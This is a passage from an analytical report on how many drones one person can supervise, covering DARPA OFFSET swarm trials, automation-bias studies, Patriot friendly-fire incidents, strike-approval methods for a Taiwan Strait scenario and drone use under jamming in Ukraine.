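The clearest goal, set for 16 November, was to launch every working robot at the start. After 35 minutes, 17 of the 91 robots had not launched. The commander still felt that the day had gone well, and it probably had as a demonstration for visitors. On 18 November, a commander ordered five aircraft to attack a fortified target that several robots had to reach at the same time, but only one took off.

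A better test would have run the same mission with 25, 50 and 100 robots and compared what the swarm achieved each time. That would have been very difficult in the field, where the weather, the plan and the targets changed between shifts. But without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether the last 50 robots helped or hindered the commander.

### How many of the hundred were physical

Some of the robots in the study were simulated. They appeared on the commander's display in much the same way as the physical ones and took the same orders. The table lists the eight recorded shifts at Fort Campbell.

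| Shift | Commander | Physical robots | Simulated robots | Scores showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 Nov | A | 93 | Up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, midday | B | 81 (118 planned) | Up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 Nov, afternoon | A | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, morning | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, afternoon | A and B | 140 | 50 | 0% (A only) |

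The numbers are for robots that were ready to use, and fewer were moving at any one time. A lone commander never had more than 93 physical robots available on these shifts, apart from the 118 that the network kept on the ground. On 16 November the commander sent out 103 different robots after the visitors left, but some were simulated. The only shift that used more than a hundred physical robots had two commanders, who divided the town and launched 110.

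Simulated robots add to a commander's work because they need orders and take up space on the display. But they never blocked one another and they carried out their tasks automatically, so they didn't cause many of the problems that overloaded the commander on 16 November. Mixing real and simulated robots also created a new danger. One commander had to select only the simulated aircraft in the launch area, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew.

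Other accounts give higher numbers. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator used Raytheon's system to control 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. That does not match any of the recorded shifts. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes up to 250 vehicles operating at once. They cannot all have been physical, because *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) puts the team's entire fleet at 183.

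The table also shows that overload did not simply rise with the number of robots. Commander A had hardly any overload with 93 physical robots, while commander B had more with only 27. The person, the stress of the day and the condition of the network seem to have mattered at least as much, but two people and eight shifts are too few to separate these causes.

### How far to trust the "Yes"

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a hundred robots. They are right in the sense that a person can launch and redirect a swarm of about this size, usually without being overloaded. The conclusion is less certain for other operators and for missions in which somebody has to identify real targets.

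Both commanders had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and typically used the headset for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues say a team member had to be in command because of the cost, the safety risks and the unfinished technology, and that any commander would need training. Those are good reasons, but a soldier who had taken only a short course would probably not do as well. One commander relied on knowing how the route planner behaved, including that it might ignore points too close together or send a robot the long way round the town.

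The workload scores also leave out changes in visual work, the kind supervisors do most. The headset could not track eye movements, so the researchers used a fixed figure for visual workload, taken from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. One commander put visual work at 35 percent of the job, the largest share. The team had discussed buying a different headset but gave it low priority, and Adams and colleagues call the missing data a clear limitation.

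The other measurements also had gaps. The noise meter worked for only part of five shifts, and in those it produced 21.9 percent of the readings it should have. The researchers filled the gaps with random values in the range of the good readings. Noise affected the estimates of mental workload as well as hearing. Half of the shifts had no usable speech data, so the researchers used an average from the model. The scores still tended to rise when the commanders were visibly busier, so they seem useful for comparing one part of a shift with another. They are too rough to establish that overload took up 3 percent of the time rather than, say, 10.

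The printed codes spared the commander from identifying targets, the job that took up the operator's hour on the imagined patrol. When a robot read a code, the software displayed the matching symbol. Adams and colleagues say the codes let the teams concentrate on making the swarm larger, and they expect that a system that misidentified real objects could increase the workload. They had tried live video at earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor and the network could not carry enough video to be useful outdoors.

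Other people also shared the work. Staff changed batteries, watched for accidents and walked through the launch area to revive disabled aircraft. If an average flight lasts 15 minutes, keeping 81 aircraft in the air takes 324 battery changes an hour. Another team member ran the software that passed on orders, and the researcher monitoring the commander also relayed messages. Somebody else did part of the supervising by telling the commander which plans and tactics to launch.

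Both commanders said talking to colleagues outside the headset added to their work. One described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots and had to keep giving detailed orders. In the interview, Adams says neither ever felt unable to continue, which can be true even if one of them was at their limit.

### Northrop Grumman's 174 robots

Northrop Grumman's trial is stronger evidence that one person can give orders to more than a hundred physical robots. By the end of the exercise, its operator controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots at the same time, using a laptop and a mouse. The operator drew areas and routes on a map, and the robots used software to bid for each task based on their location, battery level and health.

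One opening plan needed only nine tactics to send out every available robot. Three fixed-wing aircraft scanned the town, smaller aircraft set out a minute later to search three areas, and ground robots drove north a minute after that. The team kept missions going for the full three and a half hours, partly by holding robots in reserve.

The operator worked with a commander, who set the objectives and decided what to do next, and an engineer, who monitored the network and the health of each robot. Taranta and colleagues say they arrived at these roles by finding out how much responsibility one person could handle without being overloaded. There were 174 robots per person counting only the operator, and 58 counting the commander and the engineer too. With the officer in charge of field operations, eight or nine support staff and a network engineer included, there were about 13.

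The robots did a limited range of work. They could not locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings reliably, so the team mainly took part in the scouting phase. Attempts to attack hostile targets with ground robots often failed. Robots that broke down or lacked the software for a task sat idle. Taranta and colleagues blame the hardware and expect better tactics to solve the problem. They also say the operator maintained enough situation awareness, but they did not measure it or the operator's workload.

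In one run with 100 robots, the swarm detected about 600 codes in the first 20 minutes. If each code had needed a 30-second check by a person, as on the imagined patrol, checking them all would have taken one person five hours, or 15 people the full 20 minutes. The operator could manage without those people only because the codes needed no checking.

The operator could, however, use a separate radio channel to order every aircraft to land at once, which would have helped Raytheon's commander when aircraft were falling on 17 November. But the order stopped the whole swarm, so it was suitable for an emergency and not for calling off one mistaken attack. The team's robots also relayed messages for one another, while Raytheon's relied on a central base station. The operator still could not command the swarm if a single control program failed.

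### Not enough room to take off

Space can also limit the size of a swarm. DARPA deliberately gave the teams a small launch area, and Brown and Adams calculated how many of Raytheon's planned 240 robots would fit. At the minimum safe spacing, the area expected at Fort Campbell could hold 192 aircraft and 14 ground robots, 34 fewer than planned. Even that estimate was optimistic, because satellite positioning could be off by up to five metres and earlier exercises had often needed twice the minimum spacing.

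Crowding creates work for the commander as well as a risk of collisions. An aircraft that could not find a clear route hovered and tried again, using up its battery. If it stayed blocked, the commander could move it to a different height, cancel its task or order it home. Aircraft coming back for new batteries met others taking off, so aircraft on a busy mission could block one another even after a successful launch.

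Brown and Adams considered launching the aircraft in waves and judged that 90 seconds was generally enough for one wave to get clear before the next. With six waves, the last would take off seven and a half minutes after the first. The batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so some aircraft in the first wave might have less than three minutes left by then. A force with 240 drones might therefore never have them all working at once, even if one person could command them all.

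Launching from several places would ease the crowding, and drones with longer flight times would need fewer battery changes. Both would be easier to arrange over the strait than in a town the size of a few city blocks. But the drones would be farther apart, so staff could not walk over to recover and restart them.

### Since 2021

After the final exercise, Chung said the swarms' capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations" (Space War, *OFFSET swarms take flight in final field experiment*, 2021). Northrop Grumman's team planned more field tests and wanted to run its control program on the robots themselves so that one failure would not stop the swarm. It also planned to study operators in simulation, but only once new tactics were ready.

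Adams's group has since developed a way to measure visual workload from eye movements and has begun to improve its measurement of fine hand movements. Oregon State University's *Drones and swarm robotics* describes work on systems that adapt to keep one operator's workload normal. If these measurements work with a headset, a new trial could fill the largest gap in the Fort Campbell results.

Popular accounts have repeated the original finding more often than its limitations. Engineering Out Loud (2023), the university's podcast, introduced its interview with Adams by saying that one person can supervise more than 100 robots, and AIhub's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* (2026) republished that description in June 2026. Adams was more careful in the interview. She said the results made large civilian fleets for deliveries or fighting wildfires look viable, but added, "I'm not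 saying it's a final solution".

The drones in the 2021 trials were cheap and navigated poorly, so we can learn little from them about what drones can do now. The commanders' difficulties are more likely to persist, because an operator with better drones will still need to know which have finished, which have failed and which are waiting for an order.

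## Can one person judge strikes by many drones?

One person can send a hundred armed drones towards a fleet with a single order, but would not have time to judge each attack before the drones arrived. On the imagined patrol in the strait, the operator needed five minutes to decide whether to attack one boat. Someone with no other duties could make 12 such decisions an hour, or about eight if they stayed below the 70 percent ceiling on utilisation. Even at 12 an hour, a hundred decisions would take more than eight hours.

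Moving a swarm and choosing what it attacks are therefore separate jobs with very different limits. The OFFSET commanders moved swarms of around a hundred robots, but printed codes identified every target. If one operator is given a hundred armed drones, software or other people must make most of the attack decisions, or the operator must approve many attacks at once.

### One strike, step by step

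Suppose one of the patrol's armed drones comes across a vessel heading for the Taiwanese coast. Software has to detect the vessel, because nobody can watch 20 video feeds at once. A person can set the search area and the software's sensitivity, but won't know about any vessel the software misses.

The software then labels the vessel a landing craft. The operator can check the label against the picture and the vessel's speed and course, and on the patrol this took 30 seconds per vessel. For a whole group of targets, a person can only decide beforehand which features should count as those of a landing craft.

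Next, someone has to check for civilians and friendly forces. Staff can do part of this for the whole area by loading the positions of friendly ships and marking ferry routes as off limits, but that does not help with a fishing boat that has just drifted alongside the landing craft.

Approving an attack means weighing its military value against the likely harm to civilians. An operator can approve ten attacks by pressing one button, but is then judging the ten vessels by their shared label, without considering any differences between them.

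The last step is a chance to abort. A single order can recall every drone. The operator can call off one attack just as quickly, but only if they are watching that drone when a fishing boat appears.

| Step | What a person can settle for the whole group | What needs a look at each target |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Search area, sensitivity | Nothing, since software does it |
| Identification | Which types of vessel count as targets | Whether this vessel is one |
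| Civilians and friendly forces | Off-limits zones, known positions | Who is aboard or alongside |
| Approval | Maximum number of attacks, acceptable harm | Whether this attack is worth the harm |
| Abort | Recall of all drones | Whether something has changed here |

An operator who approves each target separately still does not control every step. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out the alternatives and presents a single best target. The operator might correctly approve an attack on a landing craft without knowing that the software had ranked a more important ship below it, or had discarded the possibility that the target was a ferry.

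### Why people stop checking

Automation bias leads people to act on software's wrong advice or to fail to act because it gave no alert. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants made both mistakes. Those with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than those with no aid, and some followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

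Complacency is a related problem, in which people check a machine too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A swarm operator works under much the same conditions. The review found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

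Better software can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more of these mistakes when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the patrol's software mislabels one target in a hundred and the operator judges eight an hour, a mistake appears about every 12 hours. Many operators would finish an eight-hour shift without seeing one and reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time.

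Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by at least a tenth within the first half-hour. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes an American general who described an air defence crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert while monitoring an automated system for long periods.

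In a 2004 paper on decision aids for urgent military tasks, Cummings argued that high levels of automation suit rigid tasks with little chance of failure, but not military command, where conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable. She preferred designs that leave repetitive work to software and keep people active in decisions.

### Recent experiments on approving targets

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people trust AI too much when deciding whether to use weapons. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The random feedback cut their accuracy by about 20 percent. Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first judged someone to be a civilian, which suggests that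 bad advice to attack may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found the opposite problem. The study used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), he says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

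American officer cadets also resisted bad advice fairly well. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets had ten seconds, or seven in the harder rounds, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for members of the public of similar age and education.

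Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. After allowing for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent. Even the cadets' rate would matter over hundreds of strikes. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, so an operator's trust may depend heavily on what the army says about its software.

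Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The figure is probably too high. It comes from 516 trials, about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

Labels on a video may make no difference if people can see the target clearly. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger carrying a gun, phone or camera approached friendly soldiers. The cadets aimed a simulated remote gun with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none,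 but the researchers detected no effect on the cadets' decisions. The cadets seemed to rely on what they could see in the video. A drone operator with a sharp picture of a boat might do the same, but an operator who sees only a labelled dot can't check the label against the picture.

These results suggest that an attentive person who judges one target at a time can avoid automation bias. They are much weaker evidence about an operator who must also deal with failing batteries, blocked aircraft and chat messages, because competing tasks produce complacency. The experiments support giving strike decisions to someone with no other job more than they support adding those decisions to a swarm commander's work.

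Press reports from Gaza suggest that people under pressure can approve strikes very quickly. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security quotes the Israeli study as citing reports that operators approved targets suggested by a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve 180 targets an hour. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of such quick decisions were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. If so, the commanders' choice of that level was the most important judgment.

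Operators can also cause deaths by trusting an automated system too little. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Putting a person in charge of every strike therefore prevents some errors but introduces others.

### Two Patriot crews and two friendly aircraft

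The American Patriot air defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Both shootdowns show how a person can take part in a decision without really controlling it.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly, got no answer, and fired.

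The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the failures behind that minute. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the airspace. The battery's computer used criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq.

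The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That verdict is fair to the crew, but it means a person could follow every rule and still approve an attack on an ally.

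Commanders then told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare and either did not know or forgot that the subordinate units were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F-18, which the missile destroyed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unjustified hindsight.

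The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them caused damage or deaths. But two of the 11 targets Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft, even though two mistakes is a tiny error rate across some 41,000 coalition flights. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not conditions like these, with few missiles among many friendly aircraft, and recommended more oversight and control by operators.

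Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automatic mode, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army cut training and used less experienced crews. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated, even with "a warm body" at the controls. Training improved somewhat after 2003, but similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

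Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame for such accidents on the way armed forces buy and develop software. The two explanations are compatible, because engineers and officers made the Tornado vulnerable when they chose the broad criteria, long before it appeared on the crew's screen. The crew then had a minute and too little information to correct that mistake.

After the second accident, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot launch. This made the system safer for friendly pilots. But ballistic missiles, its main targets, often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, Hawley writes. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected.

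The Patriot cases are old, and today's software may classify aircraft much better, but there is no reason to think people have become any better at judging a symbol in one minute. The Patriot crews also had an easier task in one respect, since each crew faced a single track, while a swarm operator may face dozens.

### The case for approving a mission

Commanders already approve attacks without choosing each target. A ship can fire a salvo of missiles at a group of enemy ships, and each missile uses its seeker to pick one in the last stage of flight. The commander accepts some uncertainty about which ship each missile will hit, because everything in the area at that time is very likely to be a valid target. A commander can limit a drone swarm in a similar way, with a box on the map, a start and end time, a list of target types and a maximum number of attacks.

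Approving a whole mission instead of each strike can also mean more thought per target. If five people, including a lawyer and an intelligence officer, spend an hour planning an attack on up to 40 landing craft, each target gets at least seven and a half person-minutes of work. An operator who approves the same 40 attacks one by one, at 20 seconds each, spends about 13 minutes, alone and under stress. On those numbers, requiring a person to approve every strike would formally meet critics' demands but lead to worse decisions.

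Automation can be the only option when there is little time to act. Although Hawley criticizes Patriot, he says highly automated operation is clearly necessary against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles, because they would overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot. A drone boat under attack from 30 small drones is in a similar position, and a swarm with ten minutes to stop landing craft before they reach a beach may be too.

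Setting limits in advance also fits the evidence on attention. The people who set them work before the shift begins, without interruptions, and can test the software's behaviour against recordings.

### What approval in advance leaves out

The comparison with a missile salvo weakens as the time between approval and attack grows. A missile that flies 100 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour arrives in under seven minutes, during which a ship travelling at 15 knots moves about three kilometres. If a drone patrols for two hours before attacking, the same ship can travel 55 kilometres, more than a third of the strait's narrowest width. Ferries and rescue boats that were far from the box when the commander approved the mission could be inside it when the drones attack.

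The target itself can change, as well as its surroundings. The crew of a landing craft may surrender, or the craft may be sinking and surrounded by people in the water. The laws of war protect people who have surrendered or been shipwrecked, but a drone that recognises only the shape of the hull would still attack.

It is also hard for a commander to know what the software will treat as a target, and a commander who approves a mission approves the software's definition whether or not anyone has explained it. An order may say "landing craft", but the drones act on patterns in pictures and radar returns, which may also match a car ferry or a flat-decked work barge. The crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were firing at a missile, but the computer was picking out anything that flew in a certain way and did not answer a query.

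Shereshevsky raises a different concern, which applies even when the software is always right. The laws of war allow armed forces to attack lawful targets but do not oblige them to, and forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot attack everything. Shereshevsky compares human analysts who find 100 targets a year with software that finds 50 a day, about 180 times as many. If the order is to attack every landing craft in a box, nobody has the chance to decide to let one go. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, but it suggests that the limit on attacks should depend on what the mission requires, not on how many drones are available.

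Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have proposed stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software. Under one rule, a strike would be presumed unlawful if the expected harm to civilians exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would limit strikes that harm civilians to high-value targets. Either would give a swarm's operator a clearer limit than a general instruction to avoid excessive harm, though somebody would still have to estimate how many civilians are on a boat.

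### Landing craft, ferries and fishing boats

Which method works better in the strait depends largely on what other vessels are there. Suppose that on the first morning of an invasion, an area contains ten landing craft and 90 other vessels, mostly fishing boats, with some ferries and friendly patrol boats. The drones' software is right 95 percent of the time about whether a vessel is a landing craft. It will identify nine or ten of the landing craft, but it will also mislabel four or five of the other vessels as landing craft. About a third of the vessels on its target list will therefore not be landing craft.

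Approving that mission in advance would be reckless, and checking each target is feasible because the list has only 14 vessels. At five minutes each, one person could check them all in 70 minutes, and two people could do it in 35.

Three days later, most civilian vessels have fled, and the same area contains 60 landing craft and ten other vessels. The software is no more accurate than before, but fewer than one in a hundred of the vessels on the target list is now there by mistake. Checking every vessel on the list would take one person almost five hours, and the landing craft would reach the beach before then. The case for approving the mission is now much stronger, although the operator is no better at checking targets.

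Ferries are the hardest vessels to judge, because correctly identifying one does not establish whether it can lawfully be attacked. The Chinese military has practised moving troops and vehicles on civilian ferries. A ferry full of soldiers is a lawful target and one carrying evacuees is not, but the two may look identical from above. Where the ferry loaded and which ships it is travelling with can help distinguish them, and an intelligence analyst is more likely to have that information than a drone or its operator. Some fishing boats pose the same problem if they do scouting or other military work.

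Friendly vessels may be easier to avoid because commanders can mark their positions as off limits, but those positions soon go out of date. A patrol boat travelling at 30 knots moves more than four and a half kilometres in five minutes. Identification signals also help, but the equipment can fail, as the Tornado's did.

A commander could reasonably combine the two methods. The drones could attack landing craft without further approval, but only for a short time and in a small area with little civilian traffic. They would need the operator's approval to attack a ferry, a fishing boat or any target close to another vessel. The number of drones one person can supervise would then depend on how often they need approval.

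At eight decisions an hour, the operator can judge 16 vessels during a two-hour patrol. If each armed drone attacks one vessel per patrol and every attack needs the operator's decision, one person can handle 16 armed drones. If only doubtful targets need a decision, one person can handle 32 drones when half the targets are doubtful, and 160 when one in ten is. These figures assume that requests arrive evenly and that the drones correctly identify the doubtful cases. However, the ships in an invasion fleet arrive together, and in the busiest ten minutes the operator can properly judge only two of them.

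## What would jamming, losses and fatigue do to the ratio?

In Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's drones, one person normally flies one attack drone. An operator using the best-known swarm software typically handles three, and occasionally up to eight. Larger groups have flown only in tests, and no reported combat use comes near the 96 or 200 drones per person in the Chinese broadcasts. In combat, each drone needs more attention and fewer people are available to supervise. Combat can also cut the link between operators and their drones, which may then continue the mission unsupervised.

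### Who flies a drone in Ukraine

The typical attack drone of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot watches its video on a screen or through goggles. *In the era of precise mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot* (Macaulay, 2026) reports that its crew is usually three to six people, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and guards.

The navigator in a drone team often knows more about the target than the pilot who steers the drone. RSI Europe, a drone maker, describes a navigator who leads the team, receives target data from headquarters and guides the pilot with cues such as "behind the building". The pilot may never see the target directly. An operator who replaces such a team therefore has to make the navigator's judgments as well as steer, unless software or another person makes them.

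More people support the team. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering.

Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, makes the swarm software that has received the most attention. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter, reports that one officer's unit typically uses it with three drones, while other units have used up to eight and tests have reached 25. A planner, a navigator and an operator do a job that used to take nine people, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). If the nine flew the same three drones, the software cut the crew from three people per drone to one, which is a large saving but still far from a hundred drones per person.

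The operator marks an area to search. One drone scouts it, finds a target and plots a route, and the operator orders the attack. The other drones then decide among themselves when to release their bombs. The Decoder likewise says that the operator authorises the attack once the drones have identified a target. A human therefore approves the target but not each bomb release. Each bomber can drop 25 small bombs along a trench, so one approval may release 50.

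Swarmer's software can also let drones fly to an area by themselves before human pilots take over to attack. Alex Fink, who runs the company's American business, says the technology is not ready to decide "what's a valid target", according to *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, an AFP report in Kyiv Post.

Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre told AFP in May 2026 that swarms were "in the testing phase", and RUSI's commentary says that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. All three statements can be true if three cooperating drones count as a swarm. Swarmer's founder told Defense One in 2025 that front-line troops had used the company's software in more than 70,000 operations, but The Decoder counts just over a hundred missions for the swarm system. Most of the 70,000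 were probably simpler than a swarm attack.

Automating the journey has produced some of the clearest gains. Lasar's Group, a National Guard unit that flies heavy bomber drones, assigns up to five to one pilot, who connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. If lining up a strike takes three minutes and the round trip takes 50, the basic fan-out formula allows about 17 bombers per pilot, but the unit stops at five. One likely reason is that bombers on a raid arrive close together. If all five reach their targets at once, the last one waits 12 minutes for its pilot while exposed to enemy fire.

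Cargo flights work in a similar way. The operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes for the group, and the operator takes manual control in the final minutes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Multi-drone control* (2026) that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system, but does not give the size of the groups.

| Type of flight | Drones per operator | How far it has got |
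|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV attack | 1 | Routine |
| Swarmer attack | Usually 3, up to 8 | Combat use on a small scale |
| Lasar's Group bombing raid | Up to 5 | In use |
| Cargo delivery | Several, number not given | Regular use by at least one battalion |
| Swarmer test | 25 | Tested |
| Larger Swarmer test | More than 100 | Announced in 2025 |
| Interceptors that hunt other drones | "Several" | In development in April 2026 |

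The last row comes from RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026). Euromaidan Press reports that Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade has warned that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed.

### What jamming takes away from the operator

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone and its operator use, so neither can pick out the other's signal. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that jamming may have stopped up to 75 percent of all drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine in 2024. Macaulay estimates that roughly nine in ten manually flown first-person-view (FPV) drones are lost where jamming is heaviest.

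These figures count drones that failed. Supervision can fail earlier, while the drone is still flying, and it usually goes in stages.

Jamming tends to cut off video first, because video needs far more data than a drone's position and battery level. The operator may still see 20 drones moving correctly across the map but have no picture of the boat that one of them has found. Because the display still looks normal, it is easy to underestimate how much information has been lost.

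Communication delays leave the operator less time to decide. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 12 seconds. If the picture reaches the operator three seconds late and an order to abort takes three more to arrive, the operator has only six seconds to decide. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) found from interviews with drone units that FPV pilots need an almost instant connection to fly at all. An operator who only approves targets can tolerate more delay than a pilot, but not when a fishing boat drifts into the picture and the strike may have to be aborted.

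When the link breaks completely, the operator can no longer intervene. OFFSET's commander had a mild version of this problem when the network stopped relaying orders, even though no enemy was causing it.

Jamming that degrades the link without cutting it also lowers the ratio. In the earlier queueing example, 28 drones at 30 seconds per request kept an operator busy 70 percent of the time. If broken pictures and repeated messages stretch each request to 45 seconds, the same drones need 105 percent of the operator's time. The operator would have to give up ten of them to get back under the 70 percent ceiling.

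Swarms can also clog their own networks. Ukrainian officers acknowledged to reporters that early versions of Swarmer's system exchanged too much data and overloaded the links (DroneXL (2025)). Watling reports that units also have to coordinate their jamming down to platoon level, or it disrupts their own equipment.

### What a drone does when nobody can reach it

Someone has to decide before take-off what each drone will do if it loses contact. That choice affects human control more than the number of drones does.

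| The drone's response | What a person has decided | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return, or fly back to where it last had a signal | Not to attack without contact | The enemy can end the mission by jamming it |
| Circle and wait | Not to attack without contact | The battery runs down and the target escapes |
| Continue to an approved target | To attack this target, as it looked at the time | The target or its surroundings change |
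| Choose a target | The area, the time and the types of target | Nobody checks the individual target |

Having drones return or wait when jammed preserves human control, but it gives the enemy more reason to jam them. RUSI's commentary says it is not hard to make a group of drones re-route or return when it meets jamming. But if 40 turn back together, the operator has to deal with them all at once.

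Letting a drone continue to an approved target after it loses contact can be a modest step. If contact fails two kilometres from a ship, a drone at 150 kilometres an hour arrives 48 seconds later, and a ship travelling at 15 knots has moved about 370 metres. If contact fails 40 kilometres away, the drone needs 16 minutes and the ship can move more than seven kilometres. The drone then has to find the ship again, perhaps among others of similar size, which begins to resemble choosing a target. A sensible rule would put an expiry time on each approval.

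When a drone chooses a target without contact, people have exercised all their judgment beforehand. The original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets after losing communications. CETC's claim that its swarm can finish a mission with "zero signal" could describe either of the last two rows, which are very different.

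When operators are on the loop, a drone might attack unless somebody objects within 30 seconds. If jamming blocks the objection, the drone attacks anyway. A designer can avoid this by making the drone confirm that it has contact before the 30 seconds begin, and hold fire if it loses contact before they end. Jamming can then prevent the attack, just as it can when a drone waits for approval.

### The cable that brings back one pilot per drone

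Ukrainian and Russian units can keep video and control under jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds in flight. Such drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

Each fiber-optic drone needs its own operator, as Macaulay points out, so using them to resist jamming pushes the ratio back to 1:1. The cables also snag, and an enemy can follow them back to the pilot. An army very short of people still uses these drones widely, which suggests how valuable a reliable picture is.

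Fibre would help less over the strait. A cable from one shore to the other would need to be about 130 kilometres long. Drones defending a beach, or launched from boats close to their targets, could use much shorter cables. Taiwan would also need a supplier outside China, since OSW estimates that about 90 percent of the fibre on the Ukrainian market comes from there.

### How the strait would change the problem

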